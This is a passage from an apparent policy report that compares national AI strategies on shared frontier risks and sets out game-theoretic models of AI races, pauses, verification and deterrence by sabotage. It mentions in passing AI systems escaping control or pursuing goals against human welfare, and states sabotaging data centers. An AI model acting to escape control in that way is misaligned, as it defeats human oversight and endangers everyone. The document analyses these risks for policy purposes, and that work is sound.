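The strategies devote a sentence or two, if anything, to shared frontier risks. Their drafters must have known about them, because China's 2017 plan and Britain's 2021 strategy had already mentioned such risks. Japan's second plan goes further than most by discussing AI agents that attack computer systems.

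Promises to coordinate are firmest when they concern goods or computing power. The European Commission has a budget and a list of sites for shared supercomputers. The White House proposes tariffs against allies that undercut its export controls, but no government proposes a penalty for a country that lets its laboratories skip safety tests.

### Countries or kinds of document?

Some of these differences come from the purpose of the document and not from the country that issued it.

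| Kind of document | Examples | How it treats other states | How it treats shared frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Growth plan** | The Commission's and Britain's 2025 plans, Germany's 2026 plan | As benchmarks, suppliers and customers | Leaves them out or mentions them briefly |
| **Security text** | The 2021 American commission's report, the June 2026 executive order | As threats, sometimes with a forecast | Mostly as attacks on the country itself |
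| **Diplomatic text** | The Bletchley Declaration, China's 2025 action plan, the Finnish and Norwegian call | As partners to recruit | Discusses them openly, with few firm duties |

Germany is the clearest case. Chancellor Merz signed the Finnish and Norwegian call two months before his government presented a growth plan whose main aims don't mention shared frontier risk. A change of leadership or new evidence can't explain the omission, because the government was the same and the warning was already public. Britain's shift from the Bletchley Declaration to its 2025 plan is harder to interpret because an election came between them.

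African governments' strategies and their leaders' statements can also differ in how much they emphasize safety. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, rated how prominently safety featured in each. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high, but its leaders' statements scored low. South Africa's statements scored slightly higher than its strategy. The ratings drew on only 35 statements from ten countries and the African Union, about three each, so a single speech could change a country's rating.

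Countries differ even in documents of the same kind. Among the growth plans, the American one aims for dominance and tries to keep allies in line, Canada's prepares for a cutoff, and Japan's tries to make the country hard to replace. Among the diplomatic texts, the Paris Declaration of November 2026 names AI-assisted biological weapons and a laboratory losing control of a model as dangers, but China's action plan mentions neither.

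A country's position seems to affect what it says about trade and supply, but whether a document mentions shared danger at all seems to depend more on what kind of document it is. This conclusion is tentative because the comparison covers only a few governments, which were not chosen at random. Larger samples can test parts of it.

### How the leading powers see one another

National AI strategies have used foreign competition as an argument for nearly as long as they have existed. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) closely read official AI documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, most of them published between 2017 and 2020. They found that all four countries used the same rhetorical steps to make AI seem inevitable and necessary. A German strategy warned that in this phase of digitalization "the fast beat the slow". The US Defense Department wrote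 that failing to adopt AI would weaken cohesion among allies. These passages present rivals as a source of pressure, much as the 22 European strategies that Bucher and colleagues studied do. The passages do not treat rivals as governments that might change course.

Despite their shared story about AI, the four governments wanted different things from it. Germany stressed manufacturing and ethics, France presented AI as serving humanity, the Trump administration favored free markets, and China wanted better tools for keeping social order. Some of the contrast may come from the types of document sampled, which include two defense strategies for the United States and a speech by President Macron for France.

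*Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) examines how the United States, China and the EU see one another. It analyzes 81 official documents from 2016 to mid-2023 as stories, each with a setting, actors and a plot.

| | Sees itself as | Sees the others as |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | A leader under challenge | China is the main rival and a threat to a "free and open" order. Europe is like-minded but difficult because of its rules. |
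| **China** | A country catching up, and a superpower by 2030 | The United States is the leader to overtake, though the texts only imply this. The EU is a regulator and a possible market. |
| **EU** | One leader among several | The United States is both competitor and partner. China is a systemic rival with whom some cooperation is possible. |

Each power therefore had a view of what the others wanted. This is consistent with the many answers of "barely" and "no" in the first table, because a view of a rival's aims is only part of a forecast. An American official can believe that China wants to lead by 2030 without knowing whether tighter chip controls would speed up or delay China's progress toward that goal.

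According to Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues, the risk of confrontation also depends on the subject. It is highest for chips, data and computing power, especially between the United States and China, and lower for talent and research, where the powers depend on one another. Work on norms and standards mixes rivalry with selective cooperation. Events after their sample ended fit this account fairly well. In November 2026, for example, the United States tightened its chip controls while also talking to China about AI.

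The study uses only public documents and stops before the Bletchley summit and the 2025 and 2026 plans. Its summary of the areas of competition covers infrastructure, skills and norms, but not accidents that could hurt all three powers.

### Do countries follow an American or a Chinese model?

Two larger studies differ on whether the American and Chinese strategies are unusual. Antoine and Chalmers took the most recent flagship strategy of each of 56 countries and scored it on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They scored the meaning of the text rather than just counting keywords, then grouped countries with similar scores. China was in a group with India, Japan, Singapore and Argentina. The United States was in a group with Britain, but also with Brazil, Ethiopia and Bangladesh.

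*Global cooperation on AI governance under way* (Singh, 2026) reports the opposite. Singh's team at George Mason University analyzed the strategies of more than 70 countries and several international organizations using topic modeling, in which software finds words that tend to occur together. EU members formed a cluster that balanced competitiveness with social concerns, and Latin American countries formed one that built on existing digital infrastructure. China and the United States did not fall into any cluster. Singh describes both as mainly concerned with global dominance, research and scientific expertise.

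The choice of themes probably explains much of the disagreement. None of Antoine and Chalmers' eight themes concerns other countries. A government that wants to dominate the world in AI and one that wants to modernize its tax office can therefore look alike if both write a lot about growth and data. Topic modeling can pick up language about dominance because researchers don't have to choose the themes beforehand. But Singh's article gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how far apart the countries are.

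Both studies are evidence against the idea that most governments have copied either the United States or China. Neither provides much evidence on whether governments work together. Singh suggests that so much shared thinking amounts to "something like global cooperation", but governments can copy the same text on ethics without exchanging test results.

### What "international cooperation" usually means

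Researchers sorted the plans in 31 national AI strategies from 2017 to 2021 into thirteen functions of the state. All 31 covered training and attracting skilled people, but only seven covered international cooperation. Under cooperation, the researchers list joining international policy groups, sharing expertise, joint research, common standards, and promoting the country's own research abroad. They don't list testing dangerous models or warning other countries about accidents.

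The researchers grouped the thirteen functions into three themes. They put cooperation under "promotion", along with business support and training, and put regulation, ethics and national security under "control". In other words, they saw cooperation mainly as a way to advance AI rather than contain it.

The count of seven strategies out of 31 probably misses some that mention cooperation, because the researchers recorded agreements on ethical principles under ethics. They also left out strategies they couldn't find in English, and the only South American strategy they included was Uruguay's. All the strategies were written before ChatGPT was released.

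Faveri and Bhasin coded a larger and newer sample of 74 national strategies, but their results can't show what the strategies mean by cooperation either. Their codebook lists "international cooperation" once each as a goal, an approach and a principle. They don't divide it by subject or report a total for it. The goal comes under "Become an AI Leader", an ambition they found in 59 of the strategies. They suggest that future studies add codes for AI safety frameworks.

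Standards are a common form of cooperation. *Charting the AI Landscape* (Radu, 2026) compares strategies from 25 countries at different income levels, dating from 2018 to mid-2025, and covers cooperation as one of eight subjects. A minority of governments said they wanted to lead, while most deferred to existing international standards, so part of their cooperation consists of adopting rules that others wrote. The think tank Brookings (2021) similarly understood cooperation as work on standards, compatible regulation and joint research projects.

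Latin American governments have tried to work together on AI. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes a 2023 meeting in Chile that produced the Santiago Declaration on AI ethics and a proposal for an intergovernmental council. The council would strengthen the region's AI capabilities, harmonize national policies and promote ethical norms. Smaller countries could gain expertise they can't afford alone, as EU members do when they share supercomputers. The proposal does not address harm that foreign AI laboratories might cause in the region.

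Singapore is one country that does emphasize safety. Clingendael's *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026), a Dutch think tank's comparison of four countries, describes Singapore's "strong emphasis on safety, standards, and guidelines" and its search for consensus abroad. It also presents Singapore as a model of what a country can do with limited resources, so a government with a small budget can still address safety.

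### Safety in African strategies

Of these studies, Iluobe and Selvan's work on Africa comes closest to measuring coordination on frontier risk. They read the strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the African Union, and distinguished two kinds of danger. Harms such as disinformation, biased algorithms and cybercrime come from AI systems already in use. Longer-term dangers include the concentration of power in a few companies or states, and advanced systems that pursue goals in conflict with human welfare.

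All thirteen national texts heavily emphasize development. Six (Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania) scored low on safety, while Nigeria and Morocco scored high. Even where safety was prominent, governments wrote overwhelmingly about present harms. Kenya's strategy, for example, covers job losses and the power of technology platforms. The texts contained few commitments to coordinate with other countries on longer-term dangers.

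This supports the pattern in the first table, with some caveats. Iluobe and Selvan give no count of coordination commitments, and their longer-term category covers much more than frontier accidents. They also warn that strategies often promise more than governments can carry out.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) assessed 41 African countries and found evidence of work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11, even counting work by groups outside government. Kenya is the only African country to have taken part in the international network of AI safety institutes. But Kenya and South Africa signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration. As in Germany and Canada, leaders endorsed diplomatic texts containing warnings that are hard to find in national plans.

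### Cooperation is not the same as safety coordination

A government can cooperate with many countries on AI without reducing any frontier risk. If Canada and Germany build a data center together, both gain computing power, but neither learns more about a dangerous model. Safety coordination requires countries to take joint or matching action aimed at those risks.

Different kinds of cooperation suit different partners. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) ask whether joint safety research could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They find that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for rivals. Joint research on more powerful models would be much riskier by these criteria, although joint research is one of the most common promises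 in national strategies. A government that cooperates only with allies may therefore rule out the few projects that make sense with a rival.

Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *How national narratives drive AI policy*, based on studies of pairs of powers. They argue that the United States, China and the EU tell different stories about their identity and the proper role of government, and that the resulting policies obstruct broad agreements. Ideally, they would have officials learn to understand one another's stories, but failing that, they recommend looking for narrow technical areas where the powers share a practical need. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to create in September 2026 fits this description, since neither side has to accept the other's view of AI to want a warning about an escaped agent.

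### How to measure safety coordination

None of these studies counts how often governments mean frontier risk when they promise international cooperation, so the share is unknown. A study could find out by collecting every passage that promises action with another country and recording four things about it:

- **Partner:** an ally, a rival, an international body or anyone willing.
- **Subject:** research, talent, trade, standards, or the testing and control of models.
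- **Risk:** none, a domestic harm, or a frontier danger that several countries share.
- **Strength:** a general aim, a specific action, or a conditional commitment that others could verify.

A passage would count as safety coordination only if it addressed a shared frontier danger and described something that states would do jointly or in parallel. Applied to some of the plans above, the test gives these results:

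| Promise | Partner | Subject | Safety coordination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American plan: allies adopt matching export controls | Allies | Trade | No |
| European Commission: work with "like-minded partners" on trustworthy AI | Allies | Standards | No, since it names no shared danger |
| China's action plan: share information on safety risks and threats | Anyone | Control of models | Possibly, but only as a general aim |
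| Japan's second plan: joint work among AI safety institutes | Foreign institutes | Testing | Yes, if the tests cover frontier models |

Language models could do some of the reading. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a trial in which five language models and six human reviewers classified the same six documents. The team then used its preferred model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify more than 950 texts from the AGORA database by the risks they covered, among other things. *The MIT AI Governance Map*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, describes a collection that has since grown to more than 1,000 documents, most of them American.

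The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that, with this method, the software tended to mark a document as covering a risk when the document only contained language about governance. Diplomatic promises often contain such language, so a model might count "we will work with partners on safe AI" as a plan for frontier accidents. Two people who don't know which country wrote a passage should check every positive result, and the study should report how often they disagree.

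The choice of documents matters as much as how they are coded. For each government, researchers would need a growth plan, a security text and a diplomatic text from about the same time, in the original language. Faveri and Bhasin excluded strategies that weren't in English, and they list those of Argentina, Chile and Colombia as Spanish-language. By comparing all three types of document, researchers could distinguish governments that keep shared risks out of their growth plans from those that don't address them anywhere.

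## Whether national self-interest favors racing or restraint

In a hypothetical example, ten equal countries are each deciding whether to develop frontier AI faster. A country that speeds up gains 5 but adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which the world would lose 1,000. The ten would share that loss equally, at 100 each.

A country that speeds up alone gains 5 and bears an expected loss of 2 (2% of 100), for a net gain of 3. It also imposes an expected loss of 2 on each of the other nine countries, which it ignores when deciding. If all ten reason this way and speed up, the chance of disaster rises by 20 percentage points. Each then gains 5 and bears an expected loss of 20, which leaves it 15 worse off than if none had sped up.

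| Countries that speed up | Result for each that does | Result for each that holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | n/a | 0 |
| **1** | +3 | −2 |
| **5** | −5 | −10 |
| **9** | −13 | −18 |
| **10** | −15 | n/a |

In this ten-player prisoner's dilemma, a country's payoff is 3 higher if it speeds up than if it holds back, no matter how many others speed up.

In general, let *g* be a country's gain from speeding up, *p* the probability of disaster it adds by doing so, *L* the world's loss from a disaster, and *n* the number of equal countries. A country speeds up if *g* is greater than *pL/n*, its share of the expected loss. This leaves the group worse off if *g* is less than *pL*, the whole expected loss. A collective-action problem therefore exists when *g* is between *pL/n* and *pL*, which here means between 2 and 20.

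The number of countries therefore matters. If there were only three, each would lose about 6.7 by speeding up, more than the 5 it would gain, so each would hold back even without an agreement. A large country that expected to suffer 30% of the world's loss would also hold back, because its share would be 6.

The example assumes that the risks add up, that everyone knows them, and that a country gains 5 whatever the others do. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If the 5 comes from getting ahead of the others, it disappears when all ten speed up, and everyone is 20 worse off. A country also has more reason to speed up if being slow risks domination by a faster one.

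### A model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this rivalry, in which several teams (companies or countries) compete to build the first very powerful AI.

1. **Capability.** Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
2. **Safety.** Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
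3. **Winning.** A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
4. **Disaster.** Only the winner's precautions matter. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. **Payoffs.** A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The *e* stands for enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

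For example, a team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.3. A weaker team with a capability of 1.0 can win by cutting its safety level to 0.5, which gives it a score of 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50%.

Each team picks the safety level *s* that serves it best, given what the others do. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, but its AI becomes more dangerous if it wins. These effects balance when *s* equals *μ/(en)*, where *n* is the number of teams. If *μ/(en)* is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

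More teams make the race riskier because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. More enmity also makes it riskier because beating a rival is worth more. A higher *μ* makes the race safer because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. With *μ* set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

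| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, full enmity (1)** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, half enmity (0.5)** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, full enmity (1)** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When every team knows every other team's capability, the size of the leader's lead limits how safe it can be. Suppose its capability is 0.3 higher than the runner-up's. The runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just over 0.3 lower than the leader's. Whether that is worth the risk depends on the runner-up's enmity, meaning how much it hates to lose. At full enmity (1), the leader has to keep its own safety down to 0.3 to deter the runner-up, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity were only 0.3, the same lead would allow complete safety. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity,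 up to a maximum of 1.

There are exceptions. When enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, a race in which all teams know each other's capabilities can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take risks.

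Nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for real countries, so the percentages are not forecasts. Also, in the model, no disaster is worse than a hated rival's victory. A government that would much rather lose the race than see civilization collapse has more reason to be careful than any team in the model.

### Should rivals know how close they are?

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. In its model, a race is *decisive* if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. A lead of 0.2 gives the leader a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 98% chance when it is 20.

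They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also found that states compete less when they learn their capabilities are far apart, because the result is hardly in doubt, but cut safety drastically to win when they learn their capabilities are close. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge, except in highly decisive races.

Ignorance of a rival's progress can also cause a race. During the Second World War, the United States hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail.

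Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which both states' precautions affect the risk, perhaps because the loser deploys its own system later. Such a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence on safety grows relative to the winner's, because safety becomes a public good and each state relies partly on the other's caution.

These findings complicate the advice that governments should share test results. If Washington and Beijing compare scores on how well their models can hack, they may find that they are almost level and speed up development. They can avoid some of this danger by sharing test methods, safeguards and accident reports instead of scores, although accident reports can also reveal what a model can do.

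A large lead doesn't always make a race safe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model a leader and a laggard that can deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But when hostility is high, a larger gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the model. A state that is far behind and afraid of losing may think deploying the unsafe technology is its only chance to win.

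### When restraint is in a country's own interest

Whether a country should race or hold back depends on whether the prize for being first is greater than the shared danger. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when each choice is better. In their model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build artificial general intelligence receives a benefit, *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm, *c*.

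The extra reward for accelerating alone is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.2, the extra reward is 0.3 × 60 = 18. With a shared cost of 10, each country does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. With a shared cost of 25, each prefers to keep the normal pace if the other does too, as in a stag hunt.

Even with the numbers in that second case, the normal pace is the better choice only if the rival is more than 72% likely to choose it as well (18 divided by 25). With a cost of 10, it would not be the better choice even if the rival were certain to choose it. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) makes a similar argument without the mathematics, that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

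RAND's model assumes that a second country that accelerates adds no danger beyond what the first has created, so a country whose rival is already accelerating always does the same. If the second country also adds risk, as in the example of the ten countries, it has at least some reason to hold back.

Abraham and colleagues also model a repeated version of the race, in which the countries choose whether to accelerate in each round until one achieves the breakthrough. The countries earn returns from ordinary AI products in the meantime, and each can punish the other's acceleration by accelerating permanently. In this version, cooperation is easier if the breakthrough is unlikely in any one round and if steady development yields higher returns than both countries accelerating. The threat of punishment deters less as a breakthrough becomes more likely, so an agreement may be easier to reach early.

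### How costly would a disaster have to be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two states would choose to pause work on superintelligence, defined as AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all economically relevant domains. Each state can pause, which makes its AI completely safe, or race, which creates a 15% chance of disaster if it wins. A state that pauses can still win, but its chance is lower if its rival races. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If there is a disaster, both states lose *C*, which can be much greater than 1.

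The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all race (*W* = 1) with little uncertainty about the technology. It shows how high *C* must be before each state prefers to pause. In the last column, the leader has a 73% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| A state pauses if... | Two equal states | One state ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **The other pauses too** | *C* is at least 1.6 | Leader: 0.4. Laggard: 2.8. |
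| **The other races** | *C* is at least 8.9 | Leader: 4.3. Laggard: 13.4. |

If the two states are equal and *C* is below 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause too. Above 8.9, both pause without an agreement. So if a disaster would be twice as bad as a safe win is good (*C* = 2), two equal states have a reason to pause together but not alone.

A lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. The laggard would probably lose a safe contest, so it gains more from taking risks. Roussel and colleagues also describe a situation they call "Subversion", in which a leader with a large enough lead pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

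Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects the laggard's problem to matter in practice. He argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Another approach, based on the formulas, is to make second place more attractive. If losing safely were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the laggard in the table would join a mutual pause once *C* reached about 1.7, down from 2.8. For example, the leader could offer the laggard a share of the economic benefits, or credibly promise not to use its AI to coerce the laggard.

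The 15% figure is Roussel and colleagues' judgment, based on surveys of AI researchers. If racing carried a 5% risk, two equal states would prefer a mutual pause only if *C* were at least 2.9. The assumption that a pause makes AI completely safe also favors restraint. If researchers learned little during the pause, the states would give up speed for a smaller reduction in risk.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. They cite open letters by researchers, a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, the Bletchley Declaration and the new safety institutes. This is weak evidence about how the United States and China weigh the danger against the advantage, since a government can warn of catastrophe and keep racing. Two of the paper's seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence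 until it is safe. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a KU Leuven Chair Ethics and AI essay based on the paper, concedes that the major powers still appear to think racing is worth the risk.

Martin and Kelly (2026) go further in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, arguing that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. This is right if the two are in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma, restraint is rational only if inspections and penalties make cheating unattractive. The sequel, Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), addresses part of this problem by arguing that governments can verify, report and audit the necessary constraints.

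The country leading in AI may also benefit from restraint in how it uses the technology. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers the possibility that rivals will take extreme preventive action if American AI appears to threaten their survival. It suggests that the United States could make itself safer by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten them in this way. The United States could keep its lead, but rivals would have to believe its promise.

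Some cooperation makes sense even for a country that intends to keep racing. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can benefit from making the race safer without trusting China, sharing frontier models or slowing down. For example, a warning about an escaped AI agent is useful to a country whether or not it is racing.

### The case for keeping a lead

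Opponents of a pause argue that the side that stops will lose. Roussel and colleagues report that after the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a strong argument against pausing alone. In the table above, equal states pause alone only if a disaster would be nearly nine times as bad as a safe win is good. The argument is much weaker against a pause that both countries keep.

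Dodge and Hochberg also reject mutual limits in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026). They argue that American companies would mostly obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its members ignored it. They compare the Chinese evasion they expect to German evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements. They also argue that China wants arms control because it is behind in foundation models and would gain if others slowed down.

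Their first argument is that if inspectors could reliably find hidden training runs, the likely result would no longer be that the United States complies while China cheats.

Their second argument conflicts with Salib's view that a deal could trap China in second place, but each could be right about a different kind of deal. If both countries pause development for six months, China remains as far behind as before. If they instead agree not to exceed a certain level of capability, China can catch up by developing until it reaches that level. The United States would probably prefer the pause, and China the capability limit.

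Supporters of an American lead also argue that the United States would be more careful than China, so an American victory would be safer for everyone. This argument depends on how much safety the United States gives up to stay ahead. Suppose the chance of disaster is 5% if the United States wins at a careful pace and 20% if China wins, and the two are equally likely to win. The overall risk is 12.5%. Now suppose racing raises the American chance of winning to 80%. If it also raises the risk from an American win to 15%, the overall risk rises to 16%. If it raises that risk only to 8%, the overall risk falls to about 10%.

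### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect neither a pause nor a monopoly to last. They think a voluntary pause would fail because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because nobody could verify it. They expect rivals to sabotage any country's bid for a monopoly because that country would endanger them whether it used a superintelligence to dominate them or lost control of it.

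Rivals could start with spying and bribing insiders, then damage a training run by hacking. If that failed, they could attack a data center's cooling or power, or even fire missiles at it. Building the data center underground would help little, since it can take three to five times as long and leaves the project vulnerable to insiders and hackers. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

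MAIM would reduce the temptation to race, because even a government that didn't fear losing control of its AI would gain little from a project that its rivals could disable. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the threat of sabotage clearer and less likely to cause a war by agreeing on escalation ladders, building data centers far from cities, and being more open about what happens inside those centers.

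Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that, without such deterrence, officials in an AI race could tolerate a chance above 10% of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

For MAIM to work, a country must notice a dangerous project in time and judge it correctly. A nuclear missile launch is easy to recognize, but a training run for superintelligence may look like one for a commercial model, and a better algorithm may not show up in satellite images. A government that guessed wrong could start a war over an ordinary data center. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

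*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) shows how sabotage can become routine. In its model of a single encounter between the United States and China, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but both choose sabotage. Deterrence succeeds only if the threat of sabotage makes carrying it out unnecessary, which is more likely if the two countries expect to deal with each other for a long time. A model of a single encounter leaves out that expectation.

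### Would a country gain by deregulating?

The models above assume that safety slows a country down. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, questions this assumption. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and identifies three assumptions behind it:

- **A fast country can keep its lead.** Abiri replies that AI spreads too quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
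- **Regulation slows innovation.** He replies that clear rules can attract investment and reduce uncertainty, and argues that environmental standards helped create the carmakers Tesla and BYD.
- **Deregulation makes a country more secure.** He replies that it exposes the country to cyberattacks and disinformation first, then to AI-assisted biological weapons, and eventually to AI that nobody can control.

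If Abiri is right, a country benefits from its own rules even if its rivals have none, so it doesn't need an agreement to justify keeping them. This is a stronger claim than Roussel and colleagues make. In their account, two equal states will in most cases pause only if both do.

His reply about security is strongest for risks that start at home. An American law that keeps a model from helping terrorists make a virus protects Americans whatever China does. His reply about innovation is weaker, since we may learn little from rules for cars about the effects of a requirement to hold back a frontier model for months. A short lead can also be an argument for hurrying, because a government that sees its rival catching up may conclude that any delay is too risky.

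Simulation games offer some evidence of how people behave in such a race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) presents three facilitators' reflections on 43 sessions of the game "Intelligence Rising", held from 2020 to 2024. Participants play the American and Chinese governments and AI companies, all trying to develop radically transformative AI.

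The players usually raced. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. They tended to form national blocs, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI, much as Hendrycks et al. predict. Spying was widespread. Damaging the chip supply chain slowed AI down but didn't stop it, and made the world less stable.

Several teams often reached the goal at the same time, so there wasn't always a single winner. Players sometimes agreed to slow down, usually after governments stepped in, but deception was common and players struggled to trust one another. Good outcomes still almost always required rivals to coordinate. The facilitators concluded that an agreement protecting the autonomy of both democratic and nondemocratic governments was critical.

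This evidence is suggestive at best. Gruetzemacher and colleagues rely on the facilitators' recollections, not on a count of what happened in each session. The designers made the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so its rules may make races look more dangerous than they are. Players know nobody will die if they lose, which could make them more reckless than real leaders.

### Four assumptions that decide the answer

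Whether racing serves a country's interest depends on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. If the danger is small, racing can be rational for each country and even for all of them together. If it is very large, it is in each country's interest to hold back even if others don't. Cooperation matters most between these extremes. Surveys of researchers give only rough guidance about how large the danger is, because nobody has observed a race to superintelligence.

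Being first to build superintelligence protects a country only if that country is likely to control it. Otherwise, the Americans or Chinese who "won" would suffer along with everyone else. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a country would probably lose control if it let AI systems improve themselves at full speed.

Late-2026 estimates put the American lead at months rather than years. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on December 3 the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a larger gap in hacking ability. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's founder expected Chinese and open-source developers to match Mythos, the company's most powerful model,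 within six to twelve months, according to China Books Review's *Before parity*.

These estimates measure different abilities, and the first two compare only released models. The gap between the best models inside American and Chinese laboratories could be wider or narrower. New limits on rented chips may widen it.

A lead of a few months leaves little time for the safety work it is supposed to allow, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model it would also pressure the leader to cut precautions. An article in Lawfare instead argues that a close race is the best reason for a truce, because cooperation could let both countries get the technology at about the same time and preserve the balance of power. Both arguments can be right, because a close race makes cheating more tempting and an agreement more valuable, which makes verification more important.

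Imperfect verification can still deter cheating. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 10, a country gains 8 (18 minus 10) by secretly accelerating while its rival keeps the normal pace. If the penalty for cheating is 20, inspectors need to catch it more than 40% of the time for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. But the penalty must come before the cheating country gains a decisive advantage. If a hidden project needed only three months to reach that point, inspectors who took six months to find it would not deter the country from cheating.

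Governments' strategies often take a position on these assumptions without defending it:

| Assumption | How strategies treat it |
|---|---|
| **Disaster is unlikely or not very costly** | The European Commission's 2025 plan expects AI that matches human abilities but describes no danger from it. Britain's 2025 plan judges that investing too little is the greater risk. |
| **The winner will be safe** | The American plan says nobody can reliably predict what a frontier model will do, but still treats dominance as protection. |
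| **A country can keep or close the gap** | The American plan assumes that the United States can stay ahead. Germany and South Korea assume that they can catch up, whatever their rivals do. |
| **Verification won't work** | None of the plans tests this, not even the American one, whose chip tracking could help. |

Britain's plan comes closest to comparing danger with advantage, but it covers investment in AI generally and gives no figures. None of these plans estimates how bad or how likely a frontier AI disaster would have to be for its government to prefer mutual restraint.

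## Why a plan drafted for one country may leave shared risks out

At least six factors, from the drafters' instructions to the way politicians talk about foreign competition, could explain why governments' AI plans give so little space to shared risks. These factors overlap, and the evidence for each is indirect. Most of it comes from rules for government analysis, opinion polls and research on how rivals misjudge one another.

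### Drafters work for growth at home

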